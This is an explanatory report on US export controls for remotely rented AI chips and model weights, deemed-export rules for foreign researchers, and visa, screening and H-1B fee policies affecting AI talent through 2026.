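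BIS will review all these applications case by case. Under its policies on sales, it presumes denial if the Shenzhen firm wants to own H100s in Japan, but it has no such presumption if a Japanese company owns the chips and rents them to the firm. The distinction makes some sense because an independent owner can cut off a renter's access, monitor its use and keep the chips from leaving the building.

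The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show each user, will be harder to police. ByteDance, for instance, runs very large recommender systems and also develops large language models, and both can run on the same chips. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing, but customers generally rent computing power on the understanding that the provider will not look. Recommender systems have also begun to incorporate language models, so even a provider with full access to the customer's software might struggle to classify some of the work.

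### Rentals outside the rule

The largest clear gap is inside the United States. The license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to a chip that goes from an American warehouse to a data center in Virginia and stays there. However, BIS's preamble refers to data centers "wherever located", and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to any data center anywhere.

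Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that American data centers provide about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips. The center attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The 60,000 figure is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000, but even 10,000 B200s would be 30 times the threshold that applies abroad. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance keeps a 19.9 percent stake, rather than a Chinese AI laboratory.

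It seems backward to restrict rentals in Osaka but not in Virginia. One argument for doing so is that the American government can more easily monitor data centers on its own soil. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which Rogelberg cites, suggested in May 2026 that Chinese companies probably prefer other countries for this reason. The argument would be stronger if American cloud companies had to report what they saw. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill that would allow but not require them to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

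A Chinese company can still rent chips abroad up to the threshold, apparently from several unrelated providers. Splitting one training run between distant clusters is slow and difficult, but answering users' questions is easy to divide because each cluster can run its own copy of the model. The rule is therefore likely to restrict large training runs more than the everyday use of finished models, although BIS says it is concerned about both.

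Nvidia had begun to limit such rentals itself. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported a week before the rule came out that the company's cloud partners faced a 51 percent quota for non-Chinese customers. The quota and BIS's threshold catch different providers. If the quota applies to capacity, a data center with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese firms and satisfy Nvidia while exceeding BIS's threshold more than sixfold. A site with 500 chips, all rented to Chinese firms, would satisfy BIS but not Nvidia. After the rule came out, Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

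### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The warning is awkward for companies that relied on the old opinions when they built data centers for Chinese tenants. Wiley's lawyers write that American export controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of access before the November rule. But Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements in the rule about the legal status of past deployments "significant but contestable".

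BIS presents the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". It describes the older license requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country. The older requirement's reach may depend on how "for" is read. Suppose someone built a data center in Malaysia in 2025 to serve a single Chinese tenant, who chose the chips and leased them for their whole useful life. One could argue that the seller exported the chips for the tenant, although the tenant never owned them. The opinions of 2009 and 2014 do not fully answer this argument, because they concerned providing computing capacity as a service, not the earlier sale of the hardware.

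On the other hand, BIS left the opinions in place for years while the rental business grew openly. If the older rule already covered rentals, BIS would not seem to have needed a new section, a numerical threshold and a 90-day transition. The argument that rentals were illegal looks strongest where the provider was independent in name only, and weak for an ordinary cloud company with many customers.

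### The Remote Access Security Act

The *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 2683), a bill considered by Congress, would let the government regulate remote access directly by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item under U.S. jurisdiction from a different physical location. The new authority would apply only where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

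That definition would cover a chip in Virginia if a company in Shanghai used it over the internet, even if nobody exported anything. The bill refers to "items", which in export law include software and technology as well as chips, so BIS could also apply it to chip-design programs or to a powerful model on an American server.

Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) summarizes the bill as prohibiting foreign entities from getting remote access to controlled items without a license. The bill contains no threshold, list of countries or exemption for small users, so BIS would have to settle these by regulation. It would first have to inform two congressional committees about the risk and the likely economic effects, but the committees could not veto the regulations.

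The bill might still miss some Chinese users of American data centers. Export law generally treats a company organized in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese firm's Delaware subsidiary may not be a "foreign person." The November rule is stricter about such subsidiaries because it uses a headquarters test. The bill's definition extends to negligent access, which makes it stricter than the rule in that respect, but it doesn't change the standard for criminal liability.

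The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and the bill is now with the Senate Banking Committee, with no Senate vote listed, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which went to the same committee, according to wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* page. In December 2026 the House added three other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to its annual defense bill, which often carries measures that have stalled elsewhere. The title of AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) names those three but not the Remote Access Security Act.

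### Using a model and having a copy of it

When someone abroad uses a hosted AI model, the weights stay on the developer's server, and the user sends questions and receives answers. Under BIS's long-standing view of hosted software, this is not an export of the model, because the user cannot download it. Sending the weights to another country is an export, much like sending any other unpublished technical file.

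In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created a classification specifically for model weights, 4E091. It covered models whose training had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. 757 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform that many. BIS required a license to send such weights almost anywhere, but made an exception for companies based in the United States or certain close allies.

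The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It exempted closed models weaker than the best model with published weights, because buyers could download that model instead. Even if BIS had enforced it, the control would not have stopped a company in Shanghai from using an American chatbot.

The same rule contained an early attempt to deal with rented chips. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, one of its exceptions for allied countries required some buyers to certify that they would not transfer chips outside those countries, including by renting out access. For shipments above a cumulative TPP of 253,000,000, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS wanted the certification before the first export.

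The control on model weights had no practical effect because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule deleted 4E091, so the weights of the most powerful models no longer have a special license requirement. Closed weights are still controlled, since unpublished technology is generally subject to the EAR. For example, an American developer would still need a license to send its weights to a company on the Entity List.

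These restrictions generally don't apply to open weights, because the EAR exclude published technology and software, and a developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download has published them. The exclusion exists partly because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. It lets a Chinese company with modest computing power run and adapt an American open model, just as American companies do with Chinese ones. The January 2026 limits on sharing weights trained on rented H200s are a partial exception.

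### Limits that AI companies set themselves

The law doesn't generally stop people in China from using American models, so most of the barriers are in the companies' own terms. OpenAI has not offered its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from connecting their software to its models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also excluded China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries in other countries.

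In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies by ownership as well as location. The new terms barred any organization more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organization operated. Anthropic argued that such companies could come under legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and could use its models to help develop rival ones.

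Anthropic's rule resembles BIS's headquarters test, but the two can give different results for a company that several Chinese firms own jointly. If none of those firms is the company's ultimate parent, BIS's test may not apply. Anthropic's wording seems to allow adding their stakes together, as the suspended affiliates rule does, and the company would then lose access to Claude.

Like other online services, Anthropic can see a user's account, payment method and internet address, but people can disguise all of these. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. These are Anthropic's figures about its competitors, but they suggest that a determined company can get around its ban on a large scale. An honest company, such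 as a Chinese-owned design studio in Singapore, can't apply to BIS for a license to use Claude. It would have to persuade Anthropic, which is the one refusing access.

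## When does sharing knowledge with a foreign colleague need a license?

A Chinese citizen at an AI company in San Francisco may work every day with model weights that the company would never let a customer in Shanghai download. Under the deemed export rule, showing her controlled technology or source code counts as an export to China. But the EAR contain so many exclusions that most AI work needs no license, though some chip work does.

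### What counts as a release, and to which country

"Technology" in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use a product, whether it is in a blueprint or in an engineer's head. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a company releases technology if it lets a foreign person inspect something that reveals the technology or exchanges it with that person in speech or writing. For example, a visitor who reads the settings off a chip-testing machine's screen may have received an export, but not one who walks past the machine and learns nothing about how it works.

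Someone who knows that sharing a password will lead to an unauthorized release of technology needs the same permission to share it as to share the technology itself. Having access to a properly encrypted file without the key is not a release, and neither is using a chip. For example, a Chinese student who runs programs on a university's H100s in Michigan has not received the chips or the technology for making them.

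BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats a Canadian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of China as Chinese.

The rule does not apply to naturalized citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* also lists "protected individuals" under section 1324b of the immigration statute as exempt, a group that includes refugees and people granted asylum. Under the EAR, an engineer from Beijing with a green card can see any file her American-born colleagues can.

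These exemptions probably exist partly because permanent residents and refugees have made the United States their home, and refugees are unlikely to help the governments they fled. Another likely reason is that the EAR take their list of protected people from section 1324b, an anti-discrimination law, so an employer can usually obey both laws at once.

Employers have to consider the rule before a foreign researcher starts work. *Deemed Export*, guidance from the research organization New Mexico Consortium, explains that employers petitioning for certain work visas must certify whether they will need a license to release technology to the person they are hiring.

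The rule also applies to American technology abroad. If a Dutch company shows such technology to a Chinese employee, that is a deemed reexport to China. But BIS lets foreign companies, unlike American ones, share technology they may lawfully have with regular employees without a license under certain conditions, for example after screening the employees for "substantive contacts" with China and other D:5 countries. Under the regulation, nationality alone does not prohibit access. For a deemed export inside the United States, by contrast, the person's country is decisive at this stage, however few ties they still have to it.

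### Where the research exclusions end

Information falls outside the EAR once it is published, meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Published information includes papers in a library, talks at an open conference and code on a public website. It also includes a draft that the author sends to a journal or a foreign co-author, if the author intends to make it public. A separate exclusion covers teaching in a university's catalog courses.

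The exclusion for fundamental research covers work before there is anything to publish. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The definition doesn't mention universities, so a company's researchers can qualify if they are free to publish.

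The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not all the information used to produce them. Suppose a chip company gives a university lab an unpublished processor design so that the lab can find faster ways to train models on the processor. The lab's findings can be fundamental research, but the design is still controlled technology, and showing it to a Chinese student may need a license.

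Sponsors can also end the exclusion by restricting publication. The chip company may check the lab's paper in advance for the company's own secrets, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without ending the exclusion. But if the researchers accept a contract that lets the company suppress results because they would help a competitor, the results become subject to the EAR. Government sponsors can end the exclusion too, for instance by barring foreigners from a project, and so can the lab itself, by deciding halfway through to keep its results proprietary. The exclusion returns if the restrictions expire or the sponsor removes them.

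### Which technology still needs a license

Technology that falls outside the exclusions still needs a license only if the regulations affirmatively require one, as BIS's *General Prohibitions* confirms.

Section 742.6 of the EAR contains the main license requirement for the technology behind advanced AI chips, but it exempts deemed exports. This exemption was in eCFR's *Regional stability*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, on June 8, 2026. It covers the requirements for 3A090 chips, the computers that contain them and the technology for making them. The November 2026 rule amended the section, but neither the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the changes nor Morrison Foerster's list mentions the exemption. It therefore probably survives, though an employer who relies on it should check the amended text.

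When BIS revised the chip controls in October 2023, it invited comments on deemed exports, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted, but it still had the exemption in place more than two years later. Under this exemption, a company that would need a license to send a chip to Shanghai does not need one to show a Chinese engineer in California how to design it.

The exemption applies only to deemed exports, so if the engineer opens the same design files on a trip to Shanghai, the company has made an ordinary export and needs a license. Other controls can also apply to her in California:

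- **The newest transistors.** A license requirement from September 2024 covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on all sides. Chipmakers use this structure in their most advanced products.
- **Masks for extreme-ultraviolet machines.** The same set of controls covers technology for the patterned plates that these machines use.
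- **Processor cores.** An older national-security control, 3E002, covers technology for many cores that perform several calculations at once. One of its tests is whether a core can produce more than eight 16-bit multiply-and-add results per clock cycle. AI processors far exceed that rate.

The 2024 controls on transistors and masks exclude deemed exports to people of most nationalities, but not to people from Country Groups D:1 and D:5, which include China. BIS made an exception for existing employees. A Chinese employee working with mask technology on September 6, 2024, could continue without a license and see future versions of the technology, but one who arrived a week later needed a license.

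That concession does not cover gate-all-around technology. For Chinese employees already in their jobs, the eCFR instead refers to a general license, a standing permission for everyone who meets its conditions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*, the 2024 rule added a general license that requires annual reporting, and BIS wrote the exclusions to avoid disrupting research already under way.

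### A student, a chip designer and an engineer

Suppose a doctoral student at a US university is a Chinese citizen and not a US permanent resident. She is training a language model and plans to publish the results. Her adviser needs no license to discuss the work with her, because it is fundamental research. She can use the university's H100s, and she can send her draft to a co-author in Beijing.

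If her group then decides to keep the model's weights private and license them to a company, the exclusion stops covering the weights. Her adviser can probably still share them with her, because BIS no longer has a special license requirement for weights. The greater risk for the student comes from a sponsor's confidential chip design or a contract that restricts who may take part.

A designer of AI processors in Santa Clara is much more likely to need a license. The exemption in section 742.6 lifts the license requirement for advanced AI chips, but not the 3E002 requirement, which BIS imposes for national-security reasons under a different section. If she works on the processor's cores, her employer will probably have to apply for a license before showing her the detailed design.

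If the chip uses gate-all-around transistors, whether she needs a license also depends on how closely she works with them. A designer who arranges large blocks of circuitry may never see the controlled technology, but one who works with the factory on the transistors will. A South Korean colleague hired on the same day could see the gate-all-around technology under the exclusion, because South Korea is in neither D:1 nor D:5.

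The third is an engineer at an AI company that keeps its weights secret. The research exclusions don't cover her work because the company doesn't intend to publish it. The weights are subject to the EAR but no longer have their own license requirement. Even the old requirement exempted permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States and certain allied countries, and the June text still contained that exemption.

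A Chinese engineer can therefore ordinarily work with a frontier model's weights without a license. Her employer would need to check more carefully whether she needs one if she also handled chip designs, as some engineers do at AI companies that develop their own processors. BIS could also impose a new requirement. For now, her access to the weights depends mostly on her employer's security policy.

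That is a large gap if the controls are meant to keep China from getting frontier AI, since a copy of the weights would save a competitor the whole cost of training. But the deemed export rule would be a poor way to close it, because it would treat every Chinese engineer as a risk and do nothing to stop a US citizen from stealing the weights. Limits on copying the weights would help prevent theft by people of any nationality.

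### Americans who help make chips in China

In October 2022 BIS also restricted Americans who take their skills to China. Most of the EAR regulate items, so they would not ordinarily cover an American engineer in Wuhan who repairs a Japanese machine with no controlled American content. Under the "US persons" rule, however, she needs a license to ship, service or help supply even items outside the EAR if they are for making advanced chips in China. The rule originally covered logic chips at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or more advanced, as well as advanced memory chips.

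The rule on US persons covers US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals wherever they live, companies organized in the United States, and anyone physically in the country. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in California therefore counts as a US person when she arranges repairs for a factory in Wuhan, although she counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her a design. She stops being a US person when she returns to China, but a Chinese-born green-card holder in Shanghai is still one.

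BIS has a less direct legal basis for controlling US persons' activities than for controlling goods. The EAR's statement of their scope ties these controls to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence, and doesn't mention ordinary chipmaking. BIS made the connection by telling US persons that supporting advanced Chinese chip factories could contribute to such weapons, because weapons designers use supercomputers. This argument is plausible for some chips, but the rule also covers factories that make processors for phones.

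Within days, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it worked out what the rule meant, and American equipment makers pulled staff out of the memory maker YMTC. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, also reportedly told its American engineers to stop working on development projects. *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 American citizens in senior positions at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, many of whom had spent years in Silicon Valley before moving to China.

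These people could apply for a license, change their work, leave their jobs, or give up their US citizenship or permanent residency. Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, had become a US citizen during a long career in California, but by 2025 his company listed him as a Chinese national. BIS had said in late 2022 that the rule did not cover clerical work.

In October 2023 BIS narrowed the rule to exempt people who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries, unless Chinese companies own a majority of the business. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep American support away from advanced Chinese chipmaking while avoiding unintended effects. After the change, an American at ASML could service a machine in China if the other controls allowed it, but an American doing the same job for a Chinese company still needed a license.

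The rule does not stop an American researcher from training models at a Chinese AI company, unless the work supports weapons or military intelligence. She would still need to leave behind any controlled, unpublished technology from her old job.

### Employers who reject foreigners and blame the EAR

Some employers try to avoid licensing questions by advertising only for US citizens. The EAR almost never makes this necessary, since permanent residents and refugees can receive the same technology as citizens. Genuine citizens-only requirements come from other sources, such as security clearances and some government contracts. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* likewise states that a US person may do export-controlled work unless additional restrictions limit it to citizens.

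Section 1324b forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum or recent permanent residents because of their citizenship status. In 2019 Honda Aircraft paid a $44,626 penalty to settle the Justice Department's claim that at least 25 of its job postings unlawfully limited applicants by citizenship status. The department concluded that the company had misunderstood the EAR and the separate arms regulations, both of which count permanent residents and refugees, as well as citizens, as US persons.

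An employer that hires foreigners can still be penalized for the documents it demands from them. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 after the Justice Department found that, as part of its export checks, the company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. The company did not need the passport, because a permanent resident's other nationality is irrelevant to the deemed export rule. The department advised employers to keep export checks separate from the checks on whether a new employee may work in the United States.

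Enforcement has since become less predictable. The Justice Department sued SpaceX in 2023, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people granted asylum because of export rules, but moved to drop the case in 2025.

The penalties also encourage excessive caution. A single violation of the EAR can cost a company more than $300,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher, and a willful violation can send a person to prison for up to 20 years. Honda Aircraft paid far less for at least 25 job postings. A lawyer's advice to avoid foreign applicants may therefore seem safe to a company even if it is bad legal advice.

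The people most affected by the deemed export rule have the least protection against citizenship discrimination. Section 1324b, which bans it, doesn't cover students or workers on temporary visas. It also stops protecting permanent residents who don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, although the EAR still treat them as US persons. If an AI company cites export controls when it refuses to consider the doctoral student for a job that involves training models, it is probably wrong about the EAR, but she probably has no claim under section 1324b. She may have one under the law against national-origin discrimination if the company hires other visa holders and rejects her for being Chinese.

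## How do visa and entry rules keep foreign AI researchers out?

The deemed export rule affects only researchers already in the United States, but visa and entry rules keep some from getting there. Some of these rules are meant to protect sensitive technology and single out applicants with certain backgrounds, most of them Chinese. Others apply to foreign students or workers in general, and they affect AI because many of its researchers come from abroad. The most expensive general rule, a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas, mainly affected Indians.

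### Whom Proclamation 10043 bars

President Trump signed the main American rule on sensitive technology, the White House's *Proclamation 10043* (2020), in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens who meet both of these conditions:

- They are applying for an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors, including many visiting scholars) to study or do research beyond the undergraduate level.
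- They have a tie to an organization in China that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy". Past or present study, employment or research counts as a tie, and so does current funding.

The White House defines that strategy as China's efforts to acquire foreign technologies and divert them to its military. The exemptions cover U.S. permanent residents, the spouses of citizens and permanent residents, and anyone whose field would not contribute to the strategy. Officials can also admit someone if they decide that doing so is in the national interest.

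Suppose a student has a computer science degree from Beihang University in Beijing, which has long-standing ties to China's defense industry, and a university in Michigan admits her to a doctoral program in machine learning. She will probably not get a visa because she studied at Beihang, even if she has never worked on anything military. The restriction doesn't apply to undergraduates, so her younger brother could transfer from Beihang to finish his bachelor's degree in Michigan.

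She could also come to work for an AI company, since the proclamation doesn't cover H-1B visas, although officials could still refuse her on other grounds. This is an odd result for a measure against technology transfer, because the company probably has more secrets worth taking than a university lab that publishes its results.

### An unpublished list and uncertain numbers

The government does not publish a list of the institutions or fields it considers part of military-civil fusion. The likely reason, according to *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021), is that China could use a list to get around the rule. But without a list, applicants can't find out beforehand whether their old university will disqualify them.

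Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that the proclamation mainly covered 11 civilian universities on the Entity List and applied to every field of science and engineering. The 11 include the Seven Sons of National Defense, which are Beihang and six other universities supervised by China's industry ministry. The researchers used the universities' employment reports to estimate that 2,847 of their 2019 graduates went straight on to further study in the United States. Allowing for people who left later, and drawing on press reports, they suggested that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start American graduate programs in science and engineering each year. They had low confidence in this estimate and lacked the data to make one for visiting researchers.

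Official figures suggest fewer refusals. The State Department's *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities* lists 1,102 temporary visa applications that officers found ineligible in fiscal 2024 under presidential proclamations suspending entry, compared with 1,209 the year before. Neither year's table has a separate line for Proclamation 10043, but refusals under it cannot have exceeded those totals.

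The estimate may have been too high. Many students from the 11 universities may also have stopped applying, or officers may have refused them on other grounds. The catch-all ground of failing to qualify for a temporary visa accounted for about three million findings worldwide in 2024. The tables also leave out people who lost visas they already had. Reuters' *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020) reported that the government had revoked more than 1,000 visas in the proclamation's first few months.

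### Chinese students in 2025 and 2026

The proclamation has no end date, and President Biden left it in place. In May 2025 the second Trump administration announced a much broader policy: Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will ‘aggressively’ revoke visas for many Chinese students*. Rubio did not define the fields, though almost anyone would include AI. About 280,000 Chinese students were in the country.

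Trump soon changed direction. In June he said a trade understanding with Beijing included access for Chinese students, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000 of them, which the White House later said covered two years of visas. The threat of mass revocations seems to have depended on the trade talks, much as the affiliates rule does.

Proclamation 10043 may have become broader in practice. On June 10, 2026, the Pentagon published an updated list of 188 "Chinese military companies", including Alibaba and Baidu, both developers of leading AI models. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* warns that ties to a listed company may now lead to a visa refusal, because the Pentagon describes many of these companies as contributors to military-civil fusion. For Alibaba and Baidu, the stated basis is affiliation with China's industry ministry.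 Alibaba has sued to get off the list.

A law firm inferred that visa officers may rely on the list, but its main purpose is to stop the Pentagon from doing business with the companies on it. If visa officers rely on it, a summer internship at Baidu could keep someone out of an American doctoral program years later, because the proclamation sets no time limit on past employment. Using the list this way could affect far more AI researchers than a list of 11 universities, because China's big technology companies train so many of the country's engineers.

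### The case for screening, and the reply

The White House argued in 2020 that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce defended the 2025 announcement in similar terms, saying the government would not tolerate "theft of U.S. research", the public broadcaster GPB reported.

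Defenders of screening also point out that applicants with military ties have good reason to hide them. In July 2020 prosecutors charged a graduate student in machine learning at Indiana University with visa fraud, alleging that he had concealed his service in the Chinese military. A visa officer has a few minutes with each applicant and can't reliably detect a lie, but can check where the applicant studied. Even an honest student might come under pressure later, since China's intelligence law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services.

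Prosecutors dropped the Indiana case a year later, along with four similar cases, and no court decided whether the student had lied, which weakens it as evidence. Screening students would also do little to prevent theft by employees. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer at Google with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI chips and data centers, which he could access through his job.

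The main objection is that an institution's ties are weak evidence of what its graduates have done. Sichuan University, one of the 11, had more than 15,000 graduates in 2019, and presumably most of them never worked on weapons. American law already lets officers refuse an individual whom they reasonably suspect of coming to spy or to evade export controls. In fiscal 2024 they made only 136 such findings for temporary visas in the State Department's category for espionage, sabotage and technology transfer. Defenders would reply that the number is low because intent is hard to establish in advance.

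The PIE News, an international education publication, described a fifth-year doctoral student working on AI for transportation who had been in the United States since 2018. After she visited her family in China, officials refused her a visa to return, citing Proclamation 10043. By then she had already had years to learn from her lab's work, and the refusal did not end her research, which she had to continue remotely.

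Officers also seem to have applied the proclamation inconsistently. China Daily's *Students hit out at US visa refusals* quotes a 2021 letter in which Cornell University's vice-provost for international affairs complained to the secretary of state about "unclear, localized interpretations" of it. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the subject, but the complaint came from an American university. State Department officials had said in 2020 that the proclamation would affect only a small number of people, according to the South China Morning Post. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that a rule affecting few people can still block people it shouldn't.

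Screening makes the most sense for people who trained at military academies or worked for defense companies, because those ties are evidence about the person, and much less sense for everyone who attended a large civilian university or once worked for Alibaba.

### British and Dutch screening

Britain's Foreign Office screens researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. An applicant in a listed subject needs a certificate for a particular course or research project before applying for a visa. Officials review the proposed work and the applicant's studies, employment and funding. When the scheme began in 2007, it covered only students and knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. The government added advanced conventional military technology in 2020 and researchers in 2021.

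The British government publishes the subjects covered, which include computer science and AI, and the exempt nationalities, such as American, Japanese and EU citizens. So the Beihang graduate would know that she needed a certificate, but not whether she would get one. The Foreign Office turned down 1,104 people in 2022, compared with 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016, according to figures that *The Guardian* obtained. The extensions of the scheme probably explain much of the increase. The 2022 figure is close to the American totals for 2023 and 2024, but it covers many nationalities and a much smaller university system.

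In April 2025 the Dutch education minister, Eppo Bruins, presented a screening bill under which officials would check about 8,000 people a year who wanted to work with sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. The check would depend on the technology a person would handle, not on a list of suspect countries. Dutch governments have a legal reason to avoid such lists, because in 2012 the country's Supreme Court ruled that an earlier measure barring Iranians from certain nuclear courses and sites was unlawful discrimination. Checking people regardless of nationality is fairer, but it means checking many more people who pose no risk.

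### The $100,000 fee

The H-1B is the main American work visa for jobs that require a degree. Federal law generally allows 65,000 new ones a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American institutions. Universities and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from this cap. Employers usually pay $2,000 to $5,000 in fees for each H-1B.

On September 19, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 fee for each new H-1B worker from abroad. The fee generally did not apply to people already in the country on student visas or to standard renewals (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The administration argued that companies were using the program to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers, so the fee was not meant to protect sensitive technology.

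Federal judges have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is lawful. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, and the Association of American Universities brought the first major case to reach a decision. A judge in Washington ruled against them in December 2025, and they appealed. On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee. He found that it violated the Constitution and the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules, because Congress had not given the president power to levy such a tax (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge blocks Trump's $100,000 H-1B fee as unlawful tax*). Sorokin vacated the policies implementing the fee.

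The government appealed and asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to suspend the ruling in the meantime. Three judges refused on July 24. PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reports that they accepted the states' argument that the issue was whether Congress had delegated this power, not whether it could.

The proclamation was due to expire in September, but Trump extended it for a year on September 18, even though agencies could not collect the fee. On September 30 Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked the policies under both the original proclamation and the extension. IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026) reports that Gilliam objected because the agencies had not given the public notice and a chance to comment.

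Under these rulings, employers owe only the ordinary fees. The agencies could fix the defect Gilliam found by following the proper procedure, but only Congress could grant the authority Sorokin found missing, so the appeal in Boston matters more to the fee's future.

### A replacement with different payers

The administration has also proposed a fee by regulation. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed charging $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap and gave the public 30 days to comment. The department relies on its power to charge for immigration services and says the money would help cover the costs of the lawful immigration system across four departments. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, the fee would bring in almost $8.8 billion a year. A court might well ask whether a charge of that size is still a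 fee for a service. Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026) notes that the proposal came after a judge found the earlier charge to be an illegal tax.

The two charges would fall on different employers:

| New hire | 2025 proclamation | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI company hires a Stanford graduate on a student visa | No fee | $103,265 |
| AI company hires an engineer living in Bangalore | $100,000 | $103,265 |
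| University hires a professor living in London | $100,000 | No fee |

The proposed fee would come on top of any other fees, so if the government won its appeals, an AI company might owe both for the engineer in Bangalore.

The proclamation affected the biggest AI employers relatively little because they recruit heavily from American campuses. In the first half of 2025, the government approved more than 12,000 H-1B petitions for Amazon and more than 5,000 each for Microsoft and Meta, but many were for renewals or people already in the country. The proposal would end that advantage. Even then, a leading AI company could afford $100,000 for a researcher who earns several times that much a year, while a startup would find it much harder.

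Universities were more exposed to the proclamation because they often recruit scholars directly from abroad. For a postdoctoral researcher earning $65,000, the fee would have been more than a year's salary. Some researchers could use a J visa instead, but Proclamation 10043 would then apply to Chinese researchers who had been at certain universities.

In fiscal 2024, 71 percent of approved H-1B petitions were for people born in India and about 12 percent were for people born in China, according to IANS. Companies can avoid the H-1B fee by moving the job abroad. Pavithran reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, is among the large H-1B employers that have moved to expand in India.

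### Travel bans and falling enrollment

A ban on entry from dozens of countries, which the White House widened in December 2025 with *Proclamation 10998* (2025), keeps some researchers out entirely. It covers Iran, whose citizens have long been well represented in American engineering departments, but not China or India. The University of Washington told incoming students from the affected countries that they would probably not be able to get a visa if they did not have one by January 1, 2026. Current students could stay, but the university warned that they might not be able to return if they traveled abroad.

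The AAU, the university association that sued over the H-1B fee, cites federal data showing that new international enrollment fell 17 percent in the 2025–26 academic year and graduate enrollment fell 12 percent. The Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026) reports figures from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration. By the center's calculation, the government issued 46 percent fewer student visas to Chinese applicants and 60 percent fewer to Indian applicants from May through August 2025 than in the same months of 2017.

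The comparison with 2017 doesn't isolate the effect of the 2025 measures, because the pandemic and years of worsening relations with China also fall within that period. The government had also suspended new student-visa interviews for about three weeks in May and June 2025. Cecilia Esterline, an immigration analyst at the Niskanen Center, told the Daily Herald that the available visa data do not separate the effects of policy and falling demand. None of these figures show how many of the missing students would have worked on AI.

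## Which governments stop their own experts from leaving?

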